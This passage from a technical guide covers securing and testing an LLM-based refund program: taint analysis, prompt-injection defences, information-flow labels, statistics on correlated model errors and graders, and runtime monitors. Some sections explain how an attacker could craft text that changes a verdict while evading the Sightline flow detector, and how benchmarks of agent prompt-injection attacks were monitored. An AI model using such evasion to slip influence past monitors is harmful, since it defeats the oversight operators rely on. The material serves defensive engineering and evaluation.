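To set the threshold, the authors group labelled calls into families, each a code repository and its copies. They draw one real flow from each family and sort these flows by score. For *n* families and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 families and a target of 1%, this is the tenth lowest score. If the next program is like those in the collection, a real flow drawn from it in the same way has at most a 10 in 1,001 chance of scoring below the threshold.

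Across four open models and 2,103 families that the scoring model had never seen, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows that "everything passes" would report. The total number of reported flows falls by much less, because only 12% to 14% of placeholders had no influence. Of 1,000 typical placeholders, about 130 have no influence. Sightline would correctly clear between 57 and 85 of these and wrongly clear about nine of the other 870.

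A company with only three model calls gains almost nothing from this trade. One with thousands may want it, because reviewers who see too many false alarms stop reading them.

The method takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on one graphics processor, whereas a labelling model takes about 13 seconds and costs about four cents for each placeholder it examines. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal their attention weights, but an open model can read the closed model's prompt and answer instead. In the paper's tests, this substitution changed the accuracy score by −4.2 to +3.2 points.

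### Could an attacker break the 1% guarantee?

The guarantee assumes that future programs are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Roughly, this means a new program could have been any member of that set, and nothing about it makes its flows harder to detect than theirs.

Even without an attacker, this gives an average over programs, so Sightline could miss every real flow in one program out of a hundred and still meet its 1% target. The shop couldn't calibrate the tool on its own program, because one program counts as one family and a 1% target needs at least 99 families. With fewer, *k* is zero and Sightline clears nothing. So the shop would have to trust that its refund program resembles other people's software.

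An attacker chooses the input for its effect, after the threshold is fixed. Suppose the shop let the program skip a staff check whenever Sightline found that the email had not influenced the verdict. The attacker would then want text that changes the verdict but still scores below the threshold. The theorem doesn't rule out such text. The paper includes a constructed example in which an attention head gives a placeholder about two billionths of its attention, although a different value in the same place would reverse the output.

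They found nothing so extreme in their data. Each of the 11,746 real flows on Qwen3-8B received at least 1% of the attention of 11 or more heads. But those values came from a model asked to fill in plausible inputs, and none was an attempt to evade the tool. Anyone with a copy of the tool and an open model could try different wordings in private until one escaped detection.

The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents. A policy that used Sightline's results blocked all 34 harmful tool calls. But the attacks targeted the agent, not Sightline. Even for attacks on the agent, no failures in 34 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of about 8%.

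We think the 1% figure describes ordinary use and shouldn't appear in a security case. Sightline can reasonably be used to sort alarms where a mistake would do little harm. For a call that leads to a payment, it is still safer to assume that any untrusted data in the input reaches the output.

### The customer's text can still decide the payment

That rule gives a mixed result for call 2. The code accepts only "damaged" or "not damaged", so nothing the customer writes can come out of the call as a database command, an account number or a larger amount. But the customer's text can still change which of the two words the model returns, and "damaged" releases up to $200.

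A conventional taint analysis may not report this path. The amount comes from the shop's database and the card from the original purchase, so every value that goes into the payment is clean. The tainted verdict appears only in the `if` statement above the payment. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit control influence" for cases like this, where untrusted text determines an action without any of the text appearing in it. A reviewer should find out whether the analysis tool follows conditions as well as values. If it does, it will correctly flag every automatic refund.

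Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define the property that the shop would like call 2 to have. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is the decision on question *q* given untrusted data *d*, and δ is added text that has no bearing on the correct answer, then

> *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*) for every such δ.

Qu and colleagues call this Judgment Integrity. In the refund program, flattery, urgency or instructions in the email should not change the verdict on the same vase. They reviewed 11 defences and found none that guarantees this. One of them, CaMeL, works out the sequence of tool calls from the user's request, so untrusted data can't alter the sequence. They say CaMeL fully protects against injected commands and improper data flows but doesn't protect judgement at all. The refund program is in much the same position, because its programmer fixed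 the steps in advance.

The shop can at least look for cases where the wording decided the outcome. Cai and colleagues audit recorded runs by replacing the untrusted text with neutral text and checking whether the action would still have happened. This is easy in a hybrid program because call 2 can run by itself. The shop could take last month's approvals, keep each photograph, replace the email with "I would like a refund for this item" and run the call again. It should also rerun the originals unchanged, since some verdicts will vary even when the input is the same. Staff can then examine the claims whose verdict depended on the email. Some of these claims will be honest, such as one about a crack inside a teapot that the photograph doesn't show.

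Even perfect Judgment Integrity wouldn't stop fraud. A customer might describe damage that never happened and attach somebody else's photograph. This evidence is false but relevant to what call 2 has to judge, and a careful employee might believe it too.

### Narrow output types

Limiting call 2 to two words is a real security measure that other systems can copy, though it doesn't settle the payment question. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of limit to model-run agents. One model reads the untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the model that acts. None of these can express a new instruction. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message.

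They compared protected and unprotected versions of three agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce performance where a few numbers or time slots carried all the useful information. It reduced performance greatly in bug fixing, where the acting model received a category and some line numbers instead of the full report. The refund program needs only two words for the payment decision, so the shop gives up very little.

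Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent deception. A hostile product review can't order the shopping agent to leave the page, but it can still result in a low score for the product. The agent uses the median score of all the reviews, so one dishonest review has little effect. The shop has no such protection, because the same customer supplies both the email and the photograph.

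Some researchers measure the remaining risk in bits. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a true-or-false answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit, and that a security policy may accept this even for consequential actions. Counting bits is a good way to measure how hard it is to smuggle out a command or a secret, but a poor way to measure financial risk. In the refund program, a one-bit answer can approve a refund of up to $200, and customers send 400 requests a day. The shop's daily cap of $5,000 limits the loss more than narrowing the answer further could.

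Two coding mistakes can undo the restriction. The first is to test whether the answer *contains* the word "damaged" instead of comparing the whole answer. "Not damaged" also contains that word, so the program would pay every claim that the model rejects. The second is to restrict the verdict but leave a second field unrestricted. If call 2 also returns its reasoning, and the program puts that reasoning into call 3's prompt or a database query, the reasoning can carry the customer's words there.

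### Separating the model that reads from the code that acts

Jacob and colleagues build on the Dual LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't use tools, while a privileged model uses tools but never sees the text. The privileged model handles the quarantined model's results as sealed variables, which it can pass on without reading. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the pattern by letting the quarantined model use some tools, with restrictions that take effect once it has read untrusted data.

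A hybrid program's structure provides most of this separation. None of the refund program's three calls has tools, and only code can reach the payment service. Giving call 2 a tool for looking up past orders would remove the separation, so a reviewer should treat that change as a new design.

The shop can go further by removing untrusted text from call 2 altogether. The prompt still has to identify the item, but the program can take that description from the database and ask, "Is the blue ceramic vase in this photo damaged?" The email then has no direct route to the verdict. Staff would handle claims about damage that a photograph can't show. The photograph is still untrusted and may contain writing that the model reads, so a narrower route remains open.

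Call 3 needs a different precaution because its output is free text. The main concern is that the reply could reveal other things in the prompt. The prompt currently contains only the email and a note of the outcome. If a developer added the staff's private comments to make replies sound better informed, a customer could write an email that makes the model repeat them. Taint analysis can trace this too, with the private comments as the source and the outgoing reply as the sink. The simplest protection is to keep out of the prompt anything the customer is not allowed to read.

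### Trust labels at run time

Static analysis finds the paths that data could take. A program can also label data while it runs and check the labels before each sensitive operation, which is known as information-flow control. Costa and colleagues built Fides, a system of this kind for model-run agents. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. A result that combines several inputs gets the strictest of their labels. Model calls are again assumed to pass everything on, so if any part of the prompt is untrusted, the answer is too. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and blocks the action if the policy doesn't allow it. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark.

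A policy that untrusted data may never cause a payment would block every automatic refund in the refund program, because the request always comes from a customer. Checking only the values that go into the payment is too lax and would find nothing wrong. Fides's formal guarantee about confidential data has a similar gap, since it covers direct flows but not what an observer could infer from which steps ran. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for programs that call models, also tracks influence through branches, and its guarantee is probabilistic because model outputs are random.

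What the shop needs is a deliberate exception, which specialists call an endorsement. The code states exactly which untrusted value it will act on, and within what limits:

```
allow the automatic refund only if
    the order record came from the database
    the sender's address matches the order
    verdict is exactly "damaged"
    order.price is $200 or less
    paid_today + order.price is $5,000 or less
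```

This puts the shop's decision to trust the verdict in one place, where an approver can read and challenge it, but it doesn't make the verdict more reliable.

Labels have a well-known side effect called label creep. Anything that touches untrusted or confidential data gets the label, and so does everything made from it, until the policy blocks harmless work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that remember everything they have seen. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. No arrangement prevented label creep, so they conclude that such systems also need controlled ways to remove labels. Sightline could help, since it removed half of the unnecessary labels in the AgentDojo experiment, though it has the weakness against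 deliberate evasion described above.

Hybrid programs should have less label creep because each call can start with an empty memory and receive only its own placeholders. They also make the labels more accurate. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes two labeling options for agents with memory. One label for a whole session is safe but marks nearly everything as untrusted. Separate labels for each remembered item are more practical, but hostile text can make it unclear which source an item came from. In the refund program, the code itself put each value into the prompt, so the source of every value is known up to the call.

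That knowledge is easy to lose when the program saves something. Suppose the shop adds a call that summarises each complaint and stores the summary in the customer's record. A month later, another program reads the record and treats the summary as trusted because it comes from the shop's own database, even though it is based on the customer's words. The shop can prevent this by storing the label in the same row as the summary and having every program that reads the row check the label.

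## Testing each model call and estimating the error of the whole program

The refund program pays up to $200 based on one word from call 2. The shop can test call 2 to estimate how often that word is wrong, but it first has to write down what it expects of the call.

### A contract for call 2

| Part of the contract | Requirement | How the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted input | An email from the customer who placed the order, with one to five photographs that open correctly | Code, before the call |
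| Permitted output | Exactly "damaged", "not damaged" or "unclear" | Code, after the call |
| Error limit | "Damaged" for an undamaged item on at most 2% of requests, and "not damaged" for a damaged item on at most 2% | Labelled cases |
| When the model is unsure | "Unclear" if the evidence doesn't settle the question, on at most 10% of requests | Labelled cases |
| When the call fails | Staff decide if the answer is anything else or takes longer than 30 seconds | Code, after the call |

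Code can enforce the input, the wording and the handling of failures on every request. Checking the error limit and the use of "unclear" requires labelled cases, which are past requests for which employees have established the right answer.

The 10% limit is there because a model that always answered "unclear" would never make an error. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), systems that may decline to answer are usually judged by their error rate on the cases they do answer. If call 2 sends 40 of 400 requests to staff and wrongly approves eight of the rest, its error rate is 2% on all requests and 2.2% on those it answered.

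A well-formed answer can still rest on bad evidence. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) ran 60 cases based on consumer complaints through a three-step program, first with good evidence and then with evidence that was incomplete, compressed or contradictory. Worse evidence lowered the success rate at every step, while the share of well-formed outputs tended to rise. Rahman determined success from a field in the recorded output and had no independent person judge the cases, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong.

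*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent programs. An AI agent worked out what each call needed (its contract) from a description of the call's job, without seeing the code. A second agent listed what the code enforced, and human reviewers checked both. The code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but it enforced the whole contract at only 5.3%. Most programs tested whether a reply had the right format but did much less to test whether its content was acceptable.

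The requirements involve some judgement, and Weng and colleagues found only 17% of the gaps exploitable, but their method is still a good one for the shop to copy. Somebody should write the contract from what the refund process needs before reading the code, because a reviewer who starts with the code tends to miss what it leaves out.

### Testing the code with fixed replies

A test can replace the model with a fixed reply and check what the surrounding code does with it. The result is then the same on every run, as Qi and colleagues point out. These tests would cover most of call 2's contract for a $150 vase:

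| Fixed reply from call 2 | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| "damaged" | Pay $150 once |
| "damaged", with the price changed to $201 | Send to staff |
| "damaged", with $4,900 already paid that day | Send to staff |
| "not damaged" | Pay nothing and draft a reply |
| "unclear" | Send to staff |
| "The vase is damaged" | Send to staff |
| An empty reply | Send to staff |
| No reply within 30 seconds | Send to staff |

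The tests need no model calls, so the shop can run them after every edit. They also cover rarely used branches, such as the one for an outage.

The tests in the last two rows would have caught a fault in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, which has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. Weng and colleagues found that the code allowed the action if the reply was empty or unreadable, or if the request failed. In another program, Skyvern, the policy check correctly refused a click, but the code that carried out clicks never read the decision. The shop's tests should therefore look at what reaches the payment service, since a payment can still go through after the check has correctly refused it.

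The code that scores a test also needs testing. In the experiments for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each verdict for "CORRECT" before it looked for "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every wrong answer as right and reported 100% initial accuracy for a very small model. The researchers noticed the bug because that score was impossible. A bug that turned 93% into 97% would have been much harder to spot, but running the scoring code on a single fixed reply of "INCORRECT" would have exposed either one.

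### How many labelled cases?

To test whether the model judges photographs correctly, the shop has to replace the fixed replies with the real model, and run it with the live prompt and settings on labelled cases that weren't used to write or optimise the prompt.

Suppose the shop picks 300 past requests at random and call 2 gets all of them right. If the call's true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If a call makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, so the shop would need about 3,000 cases without an error to support a limit of 0.1%.

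Each error raises the limit:

| Errors in 300 cases | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

A test of 300 cases can show that wrongful approvals are below 2% of requests only if call 2 makes at most one. A call with a true rate of 1% would pass this test only about 20% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the shop can allow 12 wrongful approvals, and the same call would pass about 79% of the time. Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty about the true rate. A safety filter in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) wrongly blocked 16% of 50 harmless requests, and the 95% interval for its true rate ran from 7.2% to 29.1%.

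The cases also have to be independent. Ten photographs of the same cracked plate give little more information than one, and so do ten runs on the same photograph. If *k* results have an average correlation of ρ, they give about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If runs on the same case have a correlation of 0.9, five runs on each of 300 cases produce 1,500 results but only about as much information as 326 independent ones.

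A call's overall error rate can be low even when its error rate on the most important cases is high. Suppose that 60 of the day's 400 requests are for undamaged items and call 2 wrongly approves eight of them. That is 2% of all requests but 13% of the requests for undamaged items. If dishonest customers heard about it and sent twice as many false claims, wrongful approvals would rise to about 16 a day with no change in the model. The shop should therefore measure the error rate on undamaged items separately. A random sample of 300 requests would include only about 45 for undamaged items, so the shop will need to collect more of these.

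### From call errors to program errors and costs

Suppose call 1 and call 2 each make an error on 2% of requests, and either error spoils the result. In 1,000 requests, each call makes 20 errors. If the errors never fall on the same request, they spoil 40 results, and if they always do, they spoil 20. The program's error rate is therefore at most 4%, however the calls' errors are related. If the errors are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.

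The chances that each limit is wrong also add. If the shop has 95% confidence in each 2% limit, it can have at least 90% confidence that both hold. Adding error rates becomes useless for long programs, since 100 calls with error rates of 1% each give a limit of 100%.

If 2% of 400 daily requests lead to a wrongful approval, the program makes an average of eight wrongful payments a day. Each payment is at most $200, so the average daily loss is at most $1,600. If the errors are independent, the program will make at least 13 wrongful payments on about 6% of days, and 13 payments alone can cost as much as $2,600. If many customers use the same wording and it leads to wrongful approvals, the errors will cluster and only the daily cap in the code will limit the loss.

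### When a second model checks the first

The shop could have a second model judge every claim that call 2 approves, and pay only if both answer "damaged". If each model wrongly approved 2% of requests and their errors were independent, both would wrongly approve 0.04% of requests, or about one every six days.

Errors by different models are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 graders that labelled products for online shops and found an average correlation of 0.34 between model families and 0.53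 within a family.

If both models err at rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For the refund program, with *p* at 2%:

| Correlation | Both wrongly approve | Highest average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% of requests | $32 |
| 0.34 | 0.71% | $565 |
| 0.56 | 1.14% | $910 |
| 1 | 2% | $1,600 |

The second model would still save money, but a shop that assumed the two models' errors were independent would underestimate the remaining loss by a factor of about 18 to 28. Neither paper tested models on photographs of damaged goods, so the shop should count how often both models are wrong on its own labelled cases.

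Newer and better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Call 2 leaves less room for disagreement, because two models that both misjudge an undamaged vase must give the same wrong verdict if neither answers "unclear".

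Unanimous agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. By the formula above for correlated results, their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree on such questions, so some of the models' errors may be matters of opinion.

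Repeating a check with the same checker helps less each time, because an error that passes one check is more likely to pass the next. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half the original answers are wrong and a check catches 70% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. If the checker always misses two of the shop's eight daily wrongful approvals, repeating the check won't catch those two.

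A checker can increase the error rate if it fails on the same cases as the models it checks. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simulation in which a majority vote was wrong on 11.6% of cases. The error rate rose to 11.8% when every case went to a checker that was 98% accurate on ordinary cases but always wrong on the 10% where the voters also tended to fail.

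It isn't clear how much using a different model helps by itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models. The pairs whose writing patterns differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Choosing a dissimilar checker should therefore reduce shared errors but not eliminate them.

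Giving the checker different evidence may be a better use of effort. Han recommends changing the source of evidence as well as the model, and *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can catch even its own errors if it has new information or a narrower question. The shop could show the checker the catalogue picture of the vase and ask which parts differ from the customer's photograph.

### Using a model to grade the answers

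Employees can label a case for call 2 with one word, but call 3 writes free text, and reading hundreds of replies after every change to its prompt takes much longer. Code can check some of this text, such as whether any amount in the reply matches the refund. A model could answer yes-or-no questions about the rest, such as "Does the reply promise anything that the outcome note doesn't mention?" *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) uses checklists of such questions, and warns that a test that relies on a model can vary between runs, just as the product does.

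The grader therefore needs a test of its own. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grades with human grades on answers to legal questions:

| | Human grade: right | Human grade: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's grade: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model's grade: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader and people agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the grader's error rate estimate was 37.9%, compared with 28.0% from people. The grader caught 97% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones. For a call that is rarely wrong, most of its warnings would be false. If eight of call 3's 400 daily replies were wrong, a grader with these rates would flag about 67 replies, of which 59 would be correct.

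A team can correct for known grading errors. If the grader flags a share *q* of all replies, catches a share *s* of the wrong ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the right ones, the true error rate is (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two grading rates in its estimates. The correction works well when errors are common, but when they are rare, a small mistake in *f* can change the estimate a lot. With the rates above and a true error rate of 2%, a team that thought *f* was 16% instead of 15% would get an estimate of 0.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in the human labels also distort *s* and *f*.

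Graders can also be too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. It gave an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2, while people gave 1.24. Its agreement with people on individual answers was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the human-rights tests of *UDHRBench* (2026), three of four graders missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers.

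A grader that works on one kind of text may fail on another. *BenGER* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini met the paper's standard for replacing a human grader on German law answers written by people, but not on those written by models. The shop should therefore compare the grader's judgments with employees' judgments on replies from call 3. The grader should preferably use a different model from the one in call 3, because Kim and colleagues found that graders accept wrong answers that match their own mistakes.

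### Repeated calls, unrealistic tests and rare cases

Running each labelled case several times adds little to the sample size, but it shows which verdicts are unstable. In Song's experiment, when the same model did two reviews, only 52% of the planted errors found in either review were found in both.

Unstable verdicts give dishonest customers a reason to try again. If call 2 approves a certain photograph 30% of the time, a customer who submits it three times has a 66% chance of a refund. The refund program checks for an earlier refund but not an earlier refusal, so it would allow these repeat claims. Sending second claims on the same order to staff would prevent this.

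A convenient test can also be much easier than the real task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. The best scored 0.905 on multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answer. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much harder the written test is. Both tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the multiple-choice test is useful for choosing a model, but not for estimating how often its written answers will be wrong.

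The shop would make the equivalent mistake if it tested call 2 only on sharp, well-lit photographs. Its cases should come from real customers and include dark pictures, screenshots and photographs of the wrong item. The shop can also use Rahman's design by making damaged copies of each case, for instance by blurring the photograph or adding a contradictory sentence to the email, and comparing the results with those for the original.

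Rare cases need a separate test. Suppose one request in 500 mentions an injury, such as a cut from broken glass, and the shop wants an employee to answer it. A random sample of 300 requests has a 55% chance of containing no such email, so a perfect score would be very weak evidence that the program handles them correctly. At 400 requests a day, the shop would receive about 24 of these emails a month. If the program mishandled 10% of them at an average cost of $50,000 each, the expected loss would be $4,000 a day, more than the $1,600 from ordinary wrongful approvals. The shop can test the program on old injury complaints and realistic new ones, and report the result separately so that the ordinary cases don't hide it.

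### Testing the whole program

Every call can pass its tests in a program that still gives customers the wrong result:

| Fault in the refund program | Why the component tests miss it |
|---|---|
| Code shrinks each photograph before call 2, and fine cracks disappear | The testers gave call 2 the full-size photographs |
| Call 1 lets through complaints about late delivery | Call 2's test cases were all genuine refund requests |
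| The note for call 3 reads "refund paid" before the payment service has confirmed it | Call 3 repeats the note accurately |
| The shop only refunds goods that arrive damaged, but call 2 approves anything broken | Call 2 meets its contract, and the contract is wrong |

A proof like those of Wang and colleagues wouldn't reveal the last fault either, because it assumes that each call meets its contract and can't show that the contract is the right one.

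An end-to-end test can find all four. The shop connects a copy of the program to a test database and a test payment service, sends it complete emails, and checks how much the program paid, to whom and how many times, which cases reached staff, and what it promised in its replies. Employees should work out the expected results from the shop's refund policy, without consulting the prompts. Checking the form of the payment request isn't enough because, as Barke and Murali explain, a correctly formed request can still be unjustified by what happened earlier in the run.

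End-to-end tests also estimate the program's error rate directly. If 300 independent requests all produce the right result, the shop can be 95% confident that the program's error rate on similar requests is below about 1%. This limit covers faults between the calls, without adding up separate error limits for each call.

But they don't replace the component tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends both, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed. One step can also hide another's mistakes, a problem that *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) describes in systems that combine text and images. For example, when call 1 mistakes a complaint about late delivery for a refund request, the program usually still pays nothing, so the mistake might appear only when a customer with a late parcel attaches a picture of a torn box. *AI Assurance* (2026)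 recommends scoring each prompt separately, so that a good overall result doesn't hide a prompt that has become worse.

Ordinary end-to-end tests rarely reach the failure branches. To test them, the shop can run the whole program with the result of one call set in advance, for example by making call 2 time out, and check that the customer gets a sensible message and staff get the case.

The most realistic test uses live requests before the program has permission to pay. For a few weeks, the program processes each request but only records what it would have done, while employees make the real decisions. One day supplies about 400 cases, with the photographs and wording that customers send. Employees should decide before they see the program's decision, because otherwise they may just agree with it.

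## Monitoring model calls while the program runs

After a few weeks of practice on live requests, the shop lets the refund program pay refunds. Employees no longer decide every case, so the shop needs another way to notice when the program breaks a rule or misjudges a vase. Code can check rules about the sequence of events, such as "approval comes before an expensive refund", if the program records the right events. People or other models have to check for wrong verdicts, and people have time to review only some of the cases.

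### What to record for each call

Each gap in the trace leaves a question that nobody can answer later:

| Field | Example from the refund program | What the shop can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 | Whether an approval came first, and how old it was |
| Case and order number | order 4821 | Whether the approval was for this order |
| Model version and prompt checksum | the values for call 2 | Whether errors began after a change |
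| Full input | the email and photographs | Whether the verdict was right |
| Raw answer | "The vase is damaged" | Whether the code read the answer correctly |
| Source of each fact | return status, from the warehouse database | Whether a customer or a model supplied it |
| Approval number and amount | approval 17, for $300 | Whether somebody approved this payment |
| Action and its result | payment requested, payment confirmed | Whether the money left, and how many times |

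Suppose the program records approvals without the order number. An employee approves a $250 refund for one customer, and a bug makes the program pay $900 to another. The log contains an approval followed by a payment, so the rule appears to hold. If the program records no approvals, a monitor can only flag every large refund or none.

There is no settled standard for these records. OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, is developing common names for details such as the requested model and the input messages. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has the status "Development", and according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project had not officially released these conventions by late August 2026. A team that adopts them should therefore record which version it uses. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring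 methods during the research for *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST.

### A refund requested before the return arrives

Barke and Murali work through a monitor for a shop that refunds an item only after it has come back. The monitor keeps a short summary of the run so far, which holds the facts established and the duties still outstanding. It consults this summary before each action:

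| Step | Action | Monitor's summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4821 | The customer has logged in, the order exists, and the customer hasn't shipped the item back | Pass |
| 2 | Check the return policy | Outstanding duty: confirm that the return has arrived before paying | Pass |
| 3 | Refund $127 | Required status "received", actual status "not shipped" | Block |
| 4 | Ask for confirmation of the return | The duty is still outstanding | The run continues |

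The refund request in step 3 has a real order number and a plausible amount, so it would pass a check of its format alone.

In this example a model chooses the steps, so it can respond to the block by making a new plan, whereas a hybrid program can respond only in ways that someone has coded. If the return hasn't arrived, the program can hold the case and check again the next day. If the warehouse lookup timed out or its result is several hours old, the program can retry it; Barke and Murali point out that facts go stale during a run. If the facts conflict, as when the customer has a courier's receipt but the warehouse has no parcel, the program should send the case to staff.

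Checking the same rule on every path before deployment can't replace this monitor, because the graph doesn't show whether a particular parcel has arrived.

Some rules require a step after an action, and blocking can't enforce them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) distinguishes a rule that a run has permanently broken from one that a later step could still satisfy. An unapproved refund permanently breaks the rule "No refund without approval" as soon as it goes out. A rule requiring a reply after a refund can still be satisfied until the run ends, and if the program crashes, that may never happen. The shop should therefore add a deadline, such as one hour, after which the monitor alerts staff.

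### One run, two event logs

A monitor reads a log of events, and somebody has to decide what counts as an event and when it happens. Barke and Murali give an example in which this decision reverses the verdict. The rule is that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a file and hands the work to a sub-agent. The log can record the agent's release of the file either when the sub-agent starts or when it finishes:

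```
Log A: agent acquires, agent releases, sub-agent acquires, sub-agent releases
Log B: agent acquires, sub-agent acquires, sub-agent releases, agent releases
```

Log A obeys the rule and log B breaks it, although both describe the same run.

The refund program could have the same problem with payments. Suppose it sends the payment service a request for $300 at 14:00:00, an employee's approval arrives at 14:00:05, and the service confirms the payment at 14:00:10. If the log dates the payment from the confirmation, it will show the approval coming first, even though the program requested the money without approval. The shop should date the payment from the request, because that is the last moment when the shop could have stopped it.

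The monitor should record an attempted action and the confirmation that it completed as separate events. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) explains what can go wrong when a monitor treats attempts as completed actions. If the monitor blocks an unapproved refund but records it as a violation, it may reject every later request, including properly approved ones. The attempt should appear in the audit history but shouldn't count as a payment.

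### What recorded runs allow a monitor to check

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference the recorded fields make. They used existing records of model-run agents from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each call looks harmless until the last. A script converted each recorded tool call into a typed event, and MonPoly, an established monitoring program, checked the events against five rules.

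Under these rules, an agent needs an earlier approval to delete something, switch off a protection, move money, send data out or operate a device. The rule for deletions is:

> □ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

Here □ means "at every point in the run" and ◆ means "at this point or an earlier one". The AgentDojo runs below all come from GPT-4o, an old model:

| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm |
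|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came early enough to prevent the final harmful call. But a monitor that stopped 29% of harmless runs would be unusable, and the authors recommend these general rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

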